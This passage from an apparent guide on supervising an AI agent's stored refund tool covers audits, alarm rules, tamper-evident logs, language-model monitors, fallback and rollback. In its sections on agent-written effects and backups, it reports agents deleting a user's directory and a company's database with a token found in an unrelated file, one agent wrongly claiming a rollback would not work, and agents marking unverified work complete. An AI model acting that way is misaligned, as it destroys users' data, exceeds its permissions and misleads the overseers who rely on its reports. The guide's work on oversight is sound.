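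| Audited calls | Failures allowed | Days at 12 audits a day | Chance of passing if 0.1% of calls fail | Chance of passing if 0.4% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 25 | 74% | 30% |
| 473 | 1 | 40 | 92% | 44% |
| 628 | 2 | 53 | 97% | 54% |

The shop has to choose a plan before it starts. If it begins with the 25-day plan, finds one error and then switches to the 40-day plan, the function gets a second chance to pass by luck, and the 5% limit no longer holds. A manager who wants to decide as results come in should use the sequential test.

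The shop can also shorten probation by auditing more. Checking all 60 payments each day would produce 300 audits in five days, but it would take about as much work as having clerks approve them, and five days might not include a weekend sale or a public holiday. A better compromise is to audit unusual calls more often than ordinary ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar example for testing automated graders. A random sample of 100 items might contain only two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Deliberately sampling more of the rare items avoids this, but the operator must then reweight the results to match how often those items occur in practice. If the shop audits half of its foreign orders and a tenth of its domestic ones, each audited domestic order must count five times as much as a foreign one in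 the overall error rate.

These audits count as evidence only for small refunds. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without carrying evidence over from one class to another.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that even one in 100,000 calls would be too many. Suppose the refund function could send one customer's bank details to another under some odd combination of inputs. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 clean calls. That would take more than four years at 200 calls a day, and nearly 14 years at the 60 calls a day it gets during probation. A fault that occurred at that rate would have about a 52% chance of appearing in a year of automatic use.

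A low failure rate per call can also hide a high risk over a long period. Taneja and Weber note that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions. One failure hardly matters if the action is a 12-euro refund, but it would be a disaster if the action is deleting a database.

They therefore exclude 13 of their 33 classes of action from promotion, including deleting data, reading passwords and changing who has access to a system. They reason that a clean record can't make an irrecoverable action recoverable. This is a sound rule for the worst actions, but it doesn't mean a person must approve them forever, because the shop can often make them impossible instead. If the account that the function runs under can't read bank details, the function can't leak them, and nobody needs to count 300,000 calls. Clerks can keep the cases where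 the danger is part of the job, such as suspected fraud.

Tests can also cover rare conditions much sooner than they would occur in normal use. The shop can create a thousand orders with missing addresses or duplicated parcels in an afternoon. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the limits of such tests with a trading agent that succeeds with imaginary money. This success is evidence that the agent can form a strategy and obey limits, but not that it can cope with a live market, where its orders move prices and are sometimes only partly filled.

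### Who signs

A person has to approve each promotion, because nobody can calculate what error rate is acceptable or whether the records cover the right cases. Weber and Taneja don't let an agent promote itself, however good its record, and Jarmak recommends leaving the final verdict with a named person. In the shop, this should be the manager who answers for refund losses and complaints. The programmer who looks after the agent is a poor choice, because a promotion counts as a success for that programmer's project. Somebody else should check the figures and whether the shop set the rule before it saw the results.

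*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* counts a change as a promotion if it lets an agent do something consequential it couldn't do before. By that standard, raising the refund limit from 20 to 40 euros needs a signature too. The evidence must also still apply, so a record from before a change of carrier or from an earlier version of the code can't support the decision.

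The manager should sign a short statement that gives the tool's exact version, what it may now do, the tolerated error rate and the date the permission expires. The statement should also include the number of audited calls, how many failed and the estimated share of errors that auditors miss. It should list gaps in the trial, such as the function having handled only 12 foreign orders, so that the manager has to read them before signing.

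## Monitoring a tool on probation and after

During probation, the example shop's refund function pays small refunds without a clerk checking them first, so the shop has to find wrong payments afterwards. It needs a record of every call, automatic checks, and audits frequent enough to catch a new fault before it costs the shop much money.

### What each call must record

Suppose an outside reviewer wants to know whether clerks approved every refund above 20 euros. The reviewer can find out only if the software saved the following for each call.

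| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version | A fingerprint of the code | Whether the manager signed for the code that ran |
| Stage and limits | Probation, up to 20 euros | Whether the call was within the permission in force that day |
| Inputs | Order 51907 and the dates the function read | Whether the same inputs give the same answer again |
| Output | A plan to pay 12 euros | Whether the plan was right |
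| Effects | The payment provider's refund number; one email | Whether the software carried out the plan once and changed nothing else |
| Caller | The agent, and the conversation that led to the call | Whether the customer had a late parcel |
| Model | Name and version of the model behind the agent | Whether a rise in errors began with a new model |
| Approval | The clerk, the decision and the time, or "none needed" | Whether approval came before payment |

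*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) adds version changes in outside services and approvals for changes to the agent's instructions. The shop needs to monitor the version changes because a carrier's new data format can break a function whose code hasn't changed.

The entry for effects should come from the payment provider's confirmation, since a request may fail. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents. Of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested, 40 never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would list all 40 as done. The agents' own reports were even weaker evidence. In 186 of 322 cases where an agent edited code and then marked a task complete, an automatic classifier found no test or other verification in between, so the log contained no proof that the work was correct, although it may have been.

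Khan and Kumar K S also make their log hard to alter. The fingerprint h of each entry e depends on the fingerprint before it:

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁, eₜ).

Changing an old entry therefore breaks every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute them all, so the shop should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place its staff can't edit. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends keeping such logs on a separate machine.

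Detailed logs are a risk because they can contain sensitive data. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own log avoids the problem by storing no content, so nobody could use it to rerun a refund decision. The shop could keep customers' details in a separate, restricted store and put only fingerprints of those details in the main log.

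A reviewer should start from the payment provider's list of refunds and look for each one in the shop's log. Starting from the log would miss any refund that was never logged.

### Signals and the faults they reveal

No single signal covers every kind of fault, so the shop needs several.

| Signal | Fault it reveals | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Crashes, missing fields, changed data types | Wrong answers in the right format |
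| Failed checks after the call | Double payments, wrong amounts, missing emails | A properly executed refund that nobody was owed |
| Shift in the distribution of outputs | A changed data source, or a new kind of request | Small errors, and errors present from the first day |
| Disagreement with a reference method on sampled calls | Mistakes in the stored code | Mistakes that both methods make |
| Known-answer test calls | Changes in the tool or in services it depends on | Cases outside the test set |
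| Human overrides | Decisions that staff consider wrong | Payments that no member of staff looks at |
| Complaints | Refunds that customers should have received | Refunds that they shouldn't have |
| Use outside the intended setting | A sound tool doing the wrong job | Misuse that resembles an ordinary request |

Exceptions and checks after the call need no human time, so they can cover every call. After each payment, the software can look up how many refunds the order has had and compare the amount with the plan. It can also look for impossible data, such as a delivery date earlier than the shipping date, a typical result of swapping the day and the month.

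To monitor the tool's outputs, the shop can track the number and average size of refunds for each carrier. Amazon's monitor detected both the miscounted events and the switch to decimals through changes in similar statistics.

One reference method is for the agent to work out a random one in twenty refunds without the function, so that the software can compare the two answers. This takes little effort, but the agent may repeat mistakes it made when it wrote the function. An auditor who checks the carrier's own record is a better reference, so the calculations below use audits.

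Complaints suggest that something is wrong but often don't identify the cause. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, recount how users of Anthropic's Research feature complained that it missed easy-to-find information. The developers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they began recording each step in production.

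### Test calls with known answers

A tool's behaviour can change even when its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 59 tools on 16 public servers for eleven weeks using known-answer test calls, which repeat an input whose correct output is already on file. Seven tools changed their responses, although their version numbers were kept fixed. Three were weather tools with new content, which is harmless. Three others worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because a library they relied on had changed. The seventh, which recommends documentation pages, drifted with no change of version at all.

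In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues secretly replaced some of an agent's tools with altered copies. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks. When software checked each tool against its recorded answers before use, the number fell to 9. By the benchmark's measure, the agent completed every task in both conditions, so an operator who watched only the success rate would have missed the errors. When the comparison was exact, all the remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. Test calls also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer but secretly copies the data elsewhere.

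The shop can make these calls safely because the planning part of the function can't pay anybody. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running online services, warns that artificial requests to a billing system could charge real customers' cards.

If a fault affected only a foreign carrier with 4% of the orders, 50 randomly chosen test calls would miss it 13% of the time, so the shop should make sure the test calls include every carrier. It should also leave test calls out of the error rate. Google's chapter *Alerting on SLOs* points out that successful artificial requests can hide the failures of real ones.

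### How long a new fault goes unnoticed

On probation, an auditor checks one payment in five. Suppose the function's error rate jumps to 5%. If p is the error rate and a is the share of calls audited, each call has a chance of a × p of being both wrong and audited, so the first audited error comes on average after

1 / (a × p) = 1 / (0.2 × 0.05) = 100 calls.

At 60 payments a day, that takes under two days. By then the function has paid about five wrong refunds, worth at most 100 euros.

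By the first audited error, the function has paid 1/a wrong refunds on average, whatever the error rate. If the rate rose only to 1%, reaching that error would take 500 calls, or more than eight days, but the function would again have paid about five wrong refunds. The audit share therefore determines how much a fault costs before anyone finds it. The table shows the averages for an error rate of 5%.

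| Share audited | Audits a day | Calls until the first audited error | Days | Wrong refunds paid | Most they could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 60 | 20 | 0.3 | 1 | 20 euros |
| One in two | 30 | 40 | 0.7 | 2 | 40 euros |
| One in five | 12 | 100 | 1.7 | 5 | 100 euros |
| One in ten | 6 | 200 | 3.3 | 10 | 200 euros |
| One in twenty | 3 | 400 | 6.7 | 20 | 400 euros |

Bad luck can make these times much longer. With one call in five audited, there is a 5% chance that finding the first error takes about 300 calls or more, which means five days and around 15 wrong refunds. Each day of audit backlog adds another three wrong refunds. If the auditor misses a third of the errors, the average wait grows by half.

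### Setting the baseline and the alarm limit

Even a function the shop is happy with makes mistakes. At the estimated error rate of about 0.6% in approved use, an auditor who checks 12 payments a day finds a mistake roughly every 14 days. Somebody should look into each one, but an alarm is supposed to mean the function has become worse.

Google judges an alarm rule by four things: the share of its alarms that matter, the share of serious events that trigger it, how quickly it goes off, and how soon it stops after the fault is fixed. Improving one usually makes another worse. Error percentages can also mislead when there are few calls. In Google's example, a service that gets ten requests an hour has a 10% error rate for any hour with one failure. One error among the shop's 12 daily audits gives a rate of 8.3% for the day, even if nothing has changed.

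It is better to count errors across many audits. A simple rule is to raise the alarm when two errors occur within 60 audits of each other, which is five days' work. A more refined method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score. In the shop's case, the weights come from how much more likely each result is at an error rate of 5% than at 0.6%:

- An error adds ln(0.05 / 0.006) = 2.12.
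- A correct payment subtracts 0.045, because ln(0.95 / 0.994) = −0.045.

An error thus counts about 47 times as much as a correct payment. The auditor can keep a score that rises by 47 points for each error and falls by one for each correct payment, but never below zero, and raise the alarm when it reaches 80. Two errors close together trigger the alarm, as do three over a longer stretch. The table compares the rules, starting from a clean record.

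| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms at 0.6% | Average delay after a jump to 5% | Wrong refunds paid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any audited error | 14 days | 1.7 days | 5 |
| Two errors within 60 audits | 60 days | 3.4 days | 10 |
| Score of 80 points | 153 days | 4.3 days | 13 |

With the last rule instead of the first, the shop issues about eight more wrong refunds, worth at most 160 euros, each time the function really breaks. But it has only one false alarm in five months, instead of ten or eleven.

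JMP's guide *CUSUM Control Charts* defines the average run length as the average number of observations before an alarm. The same approach works for measurements such as the average refund. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, a CUSUM chart with one false alarm per 370 observations detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations, while a simple fixed limit with the same false-alarm rate needs more than 40. According to the University of the Aegean's lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the CUSUM is the fastest possible chart for the size of shift it is tuned to. It is slower for shifts of other sizes, so the shop should keep a separate, cruder rule for disasters, such as ten failed payments in a row.

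How sensitive the alarm should be depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If an alarm only returns the small refunds to the clerks for a day or two, the shop can tolerate a false one every fortnight and use the first rule. A company with 200 tools could not use that rule, since even one false alarm per tool every 60 days would give it more than three a day. False alarms also add up when several signals are monitored on one tool.

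The baseline can be wrong. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a badly calibrated baseline set one agent's limit at 0.126 instead of 0.052, so a serious deviation triggered only a mild warning. A baseline from the function's first weeks would include any fault the function had from the start, so the shop should use the clerks' decisions during the shadow run instead. Each carrier should have separate baselines for weekdays and weekends.

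A baseline that updates itself can also come to accept a fault as normal. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that learns what is normal from past software releases. If engineers keep retrying a release that failed the system's check, the system eventually stops flagging the fault. In the shop, a person should approve any change to the baseline and write down the reason.

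### Fewer audits after promotion

Once the function runs automatically, it handles all 200 requests a day, including refunds of several hundred euros. Auditing one in five would take 40 audits a day. Auditing one in ten would halve the work, but the function could then pay ten wrong refunds before an audit caught an error. At 400 euros each, those refunds would cost 4,000 euros.

The shop can get more out of the same effort by linking the audit share to the amount. For wrong refunds of v euros, the average loss up to the first audited error is v/a. To keep that loss at B euros, the shop should audit a share

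a = v / B,

and every refund of B euros or more. With B set to 400, it would audit one in twenty refunds of 20 euros, one in four of 100 euros, and all those of 400 euros and above. The 60 small refunds would then need at most three audits a day instead of 12. Refusals pay out nothing and would never come up under this rule, so the shop should sample them by the amount the customer claimed.

Audits should become less frequent only for kinds of call with a long record. The large refunds that have just become automatic need more checking at first than the small ones the function has been issuing for weeks. The automatic checks and test calls use few resources and can continue at their full rate.

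Audits should not stop altogether. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* notes that occasional samples over months or years can show a slow trend, because a few missed samples won't hide it. Three audits a day could reveal a gradual rise in wrong small refunds over a season. They would be too slow to catch a sudden fault, so the shop has to rely on the checks that run on every call for that.

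### Where the comparison with canary releases fails

Software companies face a similar problem when they replace a widely used program. In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of the traffic for a limited time, while the old version handles the rest and serves as the control. In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The small share protects most users but makes the fault hard to see in the total, so engineers have to compare the new version with the old. At Google, the system that Davidovič and Beyer describe makes this comparison for hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a plain pass or fail.

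A new tool on probation handles only part of the work. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes the system used at CloudKitchens, which runs delivery kitchens. The system sensibly goes back to the old version as soon as a check starts to fail, but waits for data from a longer period before extending the new one.

However, the method needs a lot of traffic. Google's system needs at least five minutes of data, and the shop receives on average less than one refund request in that time. If a new version of the function got 5% of the requests, it would handle ten a day. If 5% of those went wrong, there would be one error every two days, and the shop would find it only by auditing all ten requests each day. Crashes and slow responses can be noticed without an audit, but a refund to someone who wasn't owed it looks like any other payment.

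Comparing versions by percentages also works badly here, because the shop's auditor finds no errors on most days, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that relative comparisons behave extremely poorly when the usual value is zero. Giving the new version all the traffic and comparing this week with last would provide more data, but Google considers such before-and-after comparisons risky because so much else changes over time. A canary release also can't reveal a fault that affects both versions, such as a carrier's switch to a new date format.

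For rare calls, a shadow run of the new version works better than a canary release. It gives the shop 200 direct comparisons a day, while a canary release sends ten requests to one version and 190 to the other. A canary release is still useful afterwards for testing the part that sends payments, which a shadow run never executes.

### Language models as monitors

Fixed rules can count refunds but can't interpret the conversations that led to them. A language model can detect that the agent called the late-parcel function when the customer was asking about a damaged lamp. It can also review thousands of call records overnight and group odd cases that no individual clerk would connect, which is how Kujanpää and colleagues use theirs.

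Such monitors depend on the accuracy of what they read. *RIVA* (2026) tested agents that look for faults in computer systems and made some of their tools silently return wrong information. The agents' success rate fell from 50% to 40% at detecting faults and from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating them. An agent with only one source can't tell whether the system has changed or the tool is returning wrong information about a healthy system. The shop's monitor should therefore be able to look up the carrier's record itself instead of relying on the dates that the refund function reports.

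A monitor's count of problems is also incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to find cheating by models in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false positives, and checked it against cheating that people had already identified. AISI still treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. The shop can test its monitor with planted errors, as it tests its clerks, and should repeat the test whenever the model behind the monitor changes.

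Language models are now commonly used to monitor other AI systems, but according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. This weakening matters more for the agent that decides when to call a stored function than for the function itself, which is ordinary code that anyone can read and rerun.

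Evidence that monitoring works in practice is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 publications that present a monitoring method or product. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate the monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside academic research, including vendors' claims about their own products.

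Google's engineers avoid what they call "magic" systems that learn their own thresholds, and prefer simple rules that people can understand. The shop's alarms should also follow simple rules, based on counts of failed checks and errors found in audits, because anyone can verify those counts afterwards. The language model can read everything else and pass suspicious calls to the auditor, who checks them in addition to the random sample. If the model's picks replaced that sample, the shop would lose its only unbiased estimate of the error rate.

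## Fallback, rollback and demotion

Suppose that early on a Monday, one of the example shop's carriers changes what "delivered" means in its tracking records. The word used to mean that a parcel had reached the customer's pickup point, which is also how the shop's contract for the refund function counts it. Now it means that the customer has collected the parcel. If a parcel arrives on time and the customer fetches it two days later, the function treats it as late, and about 5% of its small refunds are now wrong. On Tuesday afternoon, after 100 automatic payments, an auditor finds the first wrong one and the alarm goes off. The shop then has seven things to do, in this order:

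1. Stop new calls.
2. Deal with the calls in progress.
3. Switch to a fallback.
4. Find every call that the faulty version made.
5. Undo the wrong ones or compensate for them.
6. Demote the function.
7. Investigate the cause.

The first three steps don't require knowing what went wrong, so the software can start them within seconds. If the programmers look for the bug first, the function keeps making payments in the meantime. In practice, the investigation overlaps with the search for faulty calls, because knowing a likely cause helps to decide which calls to check first.

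### Stopping the function

To stop the function, the part of the software that carries out plans should refuse every plan from it. It must also refuse the plans for larger refunds that the function prepares for clerks to approve, because the function misreads the same field there. The shop should also hide the function from the agent, which might otherwise keep calling it and getting refusals.

Calls that are halfway through need more care. If the software hasn't yet sent the payment, it can cancel the plan. If it has sent the payment but received no reply, it should leave the order marked "refund in progress" until the payment provider confirms what happened, so that no clerk pays the customer again. If the money has gone out, the software should still write the note on the order so that the shop's records include the payment, even though the refund may be wrong.

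### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | Suitable when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the tool | The fault arrived with the latest version | The cause is outside the code, or the earlier version has its own faults |
| Fresh reasoning by the agent | The stored code can't cope with a new data layout | The agent relies on the same bad data, or can act without approval |
| A person | Staff have time and still know the job | There are too many requests, or staff rely on the same bad data |
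| No action | A delay does little harm | The harm grows while nobody acts |

An earlier version of the refund function would make the same mistake, because it reads the same field. The agent might too, and even if it didn't, letting its new code pay refunds would replace a tested tool with an untested one. The agent should therefore only prepare plans for a clerk. Clerks can also make the mistake if they see only the word "delivered", so their screen should show the carrier's full list of scans.

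When the alarm goes off, nobody knows the cause yet. The shop could hold all refunds for an hour or two and then pass them to clerks, who decide without seeing the function's plans. A customer can wait that long for 12 euros. In Amazon's warehouse, the blockage from a conveyor fault spreads within minutes, so doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice for a tool that responds to such faults.

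### Why an unused fallback decays

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks in large online systems, according to AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. It describes an outage from around 2001. Amazon's shopping site had started showing delivery speeds beside products, and each web server kept a cache (a temporary local copy) of the data because the main database couldn't handle that many requests. If a cache failed, the server's fallback was to query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the requests locked up the database. This took down the whole website and stopped warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery speeds.

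A fallback that rarely runs can contain faults that go unnoticed for years, and the people who wrote it may have forgotten how it works by the time it is needed. It is also hard to test. Testing the failure of one cache, for example, would not have revealed what happened when all the caches failed. AWS prefers to make the main system more reliable or to let the caller try again later. If a fallback is essential, AWS recommends running it continually in production alongside the main method.

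Clerks lose practice too. After a year of automatic use, some may never have decided a refund themselves, and the shop may have moved others to different work. If the function then stops, the clerks' load jumps from almost nothing to 200 requests a day. The shop can keep them in practice by giving them a random one in twenty requests without showing them the function's plan. To test whether they can handle the full load, the shop should also switch the function off for a whole day a few times a year, preferably on busy days, and count the requests still waiting at closing time.

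An agent that serves as the fallback also needs practice working without tools. Kujanpää and colleagues report that Amazon's warehouse agent, whose training included work without tools, was right on 96.9% of alarms with its tools switched off, compared with 97.2% for an agent trained without any tools.

### Reverting the code and reversing its effects

"Rollback" can mean going back to an earlier version of a tool or undoing what a faulty version did. Going back to an earlier version affects only future calls. For example, if the faulty version paid customers money they weren't owed, restoring the earlier version doesn't recover that money.

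*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an effect exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the effect must be able to restore that state without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. Most of the refund function's effects fail at least one of these conditions.

| Effect of a wrong refund | Can the shop restore the earlier state? | Compensation |
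|---|---|---|
| A note on the order | Yes, if nobody outside has seen or acted on it | Add a correction |
| 12 euros paid to the customer | No, the customer has the money | Ask for it back, or accept the loss |
| An email about the delay | No, the customer may have read it | Send a second email if the first could mislead |
| A claim that the accounts department made against the carrier because of the note | No, the carrier has received it | Withdraw the claim |

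It can be hard to judge in advance which effects are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a register of 536 tools, of which 203 change something, 115 of them irreversibly. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, the new rating matched the draft for only 75. Most of the others moved to a class whose effects are harder to undo.

Even an exact restoration can erase later work. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited a different paragraph, and the software then restored the copy saved at the start, which removed both edits. A merge that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit, but it changed nothing when both edits were on the same line. In a test with Git, which keeps the history of a software project, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's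 change in place. The tests used a few artificial files, so they show that such losses can happen but not how often. If the shop restored Sunday's database to remove five wrong notes, it would also lose two days of orders.

A conditional reversal avoids this by restoring the old value only if the current value is still the one the tool wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, the method restored values that nobody had changed since and left the others for a person to resolve.

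### Compensation when nothing can be undone

Compensation is a further action that makes up for an action's effect without restoring the earlier state. Kang and colleagues trace its use in agents to the saga, a database design from 1987. The agent system SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if a later step fails. *NaSh* (2025) points out that some services let a caller undo an action only within a time limit, and others undo the action but keep the payment.

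Compensation can also fail. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends recording the compensation's progress and making each step safe to repeat, so that a restart doesn't compensate for the same error twice. If compensation still can't finish, the system should alert a person with the details. Microsoft also recommends placing irreversible steps after all the important checks.

Staff should write and test the fallback, rollback and demotion steps before the tool goes live, because an agent that improvises them can make matters worse. In one case, an agent trying to undo an error mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*). Staff also should not rely on an agent to tell them what they can recover. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a user's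 database and then told him that a rollback would not work (Fortune, 2025), but he recovered the data by hand.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) proposes holding an agent's irreversible effects until the software has validated the whole task. The shop could instead hold each automatic payment for 24 hours while audits continue. It could then have cancelled the last 60 payments when the alarm went off on Tuesday, including about three of the five wrong ones. A 48-hour hold would have caught all five. Such a delay is probably not worthwhile for a payment of 12 euros, but it may well be for one of 400.

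### Tracing the 100 payments

The shop has to find out when the fault began to know which payments to check, and one audited error doesn't show this. The shop starts from the payment provider's list of refunds, matches each refund to the log, and picks out those made by the current version. The auditor works back from Tuesday and finds that the odd collection times start on Monday morning, and the carrier confirms the change. The auditor also checks some payments from the week before, in case there was an earlier fault.

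That leaves the 100 payments since Monday. The auditor had already checked 20 of them, and checking the other 80 takes about four hours at three minutes each. Checking only parcels that went to pickup points would be quicker, but it could miss a second fault that nobody suspects.

| Finding | Payments | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95 | None |
| Nothing owed | 4 | Let the customers keep 52 euros in total, and correct the notes |
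| Refund owed, but too high | 1 | Let the customer keep the extra 6 euros, and correct the note |

Asking for 58 euros back from five people who did nothing wrong would use up staff time and goodwill worth more than the money recovered. The shop also withdraws two claims its accounts department made against the carrier. If the function had underpaid customers, the shop should pay them the rest without waiting for complaints.

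The search should also cover the larger refunds. Clerks reviewed about 230 of the function's plans for these in the same 40 hours. If 5% of those plans were wrong too, about 12 were bad, and clerks who catch 65% of errors would have let about four through. They may have missed more, because the date on their screen came from the same field. Each of these mistakes could cost several hundred euros, so the auditor should check the large refunds before the small ones.

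A good log makes it much quicker to correct a tool's outside effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a record later proves wrong, the operator has a limited list of effects to correct. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

### Backups that the agent could delete

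Fallback, rollback and demotion all depend on records that survive the fault. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, and the same command put the backups out of the company's reach. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

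According to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, the founder wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Staff began to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, had recovered the data by the following Monday.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no delay when a program sent the same command directly. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, although Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it used for the recovery. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions, and also delays the deletion of backups.

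None of these accounts mentions a tool that the agent had written for itself, but their lesson about credentials applies to such tools. A backup is not a safe fallback if the agent can delete it with the same token as the original, because a single mistake can remove both. The shop should keep its log, its order backups and the earlier versions of the function under an account that neither the function nor the agent can use. It should then try to delete a test backup with the agent's credentials to confirm that the deletion fails, and occasionally restore a backup to make sure that it works.

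### Automatic rollback and demotion at Microsoft Azure

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes how agents repair network faults at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and how the system takes authority away from them after failures. The system has five levels of autonomy, four of which roughly match the stages of deployment for a single tool.

| Level | What the agent may do | Closest stage |
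|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Suggest actions for a person to carry out | Dry run |
| Supervised | Act after a person approves | Approved use |
| Monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing afterwards | Probation |
| Autonomous | Act without people in approved categories of incident | Automatic use |
| Self-improving | Also refine its own procedures | None |

To move up a level, an agent has to do well enough for a minimum period on all of five measures:

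- the share of incidents it resolves correctly without people
- the average time it takes
- the share of its actions that were wrong or unnecessary
- how often the system rolls its actions back
- how often people override it

As with the clerks' correction rate, a fall in overrides may only mean that people have stopped checking. Rollbacks also become rarer if the checks that trigger them miss faults.

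Before each repair, the system estimates the repair's blast radius, which is the most it could affect if it went wrong. The system works out which services and customers depend on the device, whether other equipment could take over, and whether repairs already under way would add to the harm. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the system blocks the repair and calls an engineer. Otherwise it saves the device's settings, makes the repair and monitors the result for a while. If the checks fail or the network's health gets worse, it restores the saved settings without asking anyone.

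A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or demotes a tool when its failures pass a limit. Azure has one for each category of incident, so an agent that starts to mishandle one category loses authority only over that category. Another covers the whole system and can return everything to the advisory level if failures rise across all categories. The shop could likewise have a breaker for each carrier and one for the whole function. A breaker for the carrier with the pickup points would leave the other carriers' refunds running, but only if the shop already knew that the fault was confined to that carrier.

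Malik reports that, for well-understood kinds of failure, the agents resolve over 90% of incidents without human help, usually in minutes instead of hours. They act needlessly in under 5% of cases, and none of those actions visibly affected customers. These are good results, but Malik, who works on the system, publishes neither the thresholds nor the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence an agent needs for promotion, or how common serious failures could be without any appearing in the record. The design also assumes that every action is reversible, which is more realistic for router settings than for refunds. A 5% rate of needless refunds would be far too high for the shop.

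### Demoting automatically and promoting by hand

If an alarm goes off at six on a Friday evening and the manager returns at nine on Monday, a function on probation makes about 157 more payments in the meantime. At an error rate of 5%, about eight of them would be wrong, worth at most 160 euros in total. In automatic use, the function would handle about 525 requests over the same weekend, some for several hundred euros. An unnecessary demotion from probation would cost much less, because clerks would need only about half an hour a day to approve the 60 small refunds.

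Demotion and promotion also require different information. The software can demote a tool once its failures pass a limit, but promoting one still requires the manager's judgement. Anthropic describes an automatic demotion of this kind in Claude Code, which returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

More checking isn't safer if it makes an urgent response too slow. A breaker that demotes 200 tools at once could also overload the people who have to approve their calls, much as the failed caches overloaded Amazon's database. A company with that many tools should decide beforehand which ones it would switch off instead.

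After the emergency stop, the software should return the refund function to approved use by default, and a manager can move it back to an earlier stage. For the pickup-point fault, a dry run makes more sense until a repair is ready, because the function's plans are still wrong and would waste the clerks' time.

### Keeping a tool from flipping between stages

Ordinary software circuit breakers reset themselves. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker*, calls go through normally while the breaker is "closed". Too many failures within a set period "open" it, which blocks calls and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes "half-open" and tests whether calls work again. In an older version, Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a set number of consecutive successes closes the half-open breaker, and a single failure reopens it.

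Retrying after a timeout suits an overloaded service, which often recovers by itself, but waiting doesn't fix a faulty function. If ten good refunds in a row were enough to close the circuit breaker, a function that got 5% of refunds wrong would pass about 60% of the time and soon fail again. The breaker also has to count errors found in audits, not only crashes.

AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends letting administrators force a breaker open or closed. As with the function's limits, any clerk should be able to open it, but only the manager should close it. After a real fault, the manager needs to know the cause and see new evidence from the repaired version before closing it.

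A false alarm shouldn't require a whole new trial. Under the rule that any audited error raises the alarm, a healthy function triggers one about every 14 days. If each alarm led to five days of approved use, the function would spend about a quarter of its time in that stage. Under the slower scoring rule, which gives a false alarm about every 153 days, it would spend about 3%. The shop could keep the quick rule and let the manager restore the function to its former stage as soon as the search finds no new fault. The audited error would still count in the function's record, so a run of supposedly false alarms would eventually show that the function is worse than the shop thought.

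The shop should also limit how often it restores the function. After, say, three demotions for real faults in six months, the function should stay in approved use until someone reviews its design. The function may cover too many carriers, or the job may change too often for stored code.

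## Changes that send a tool back to an earlier stage

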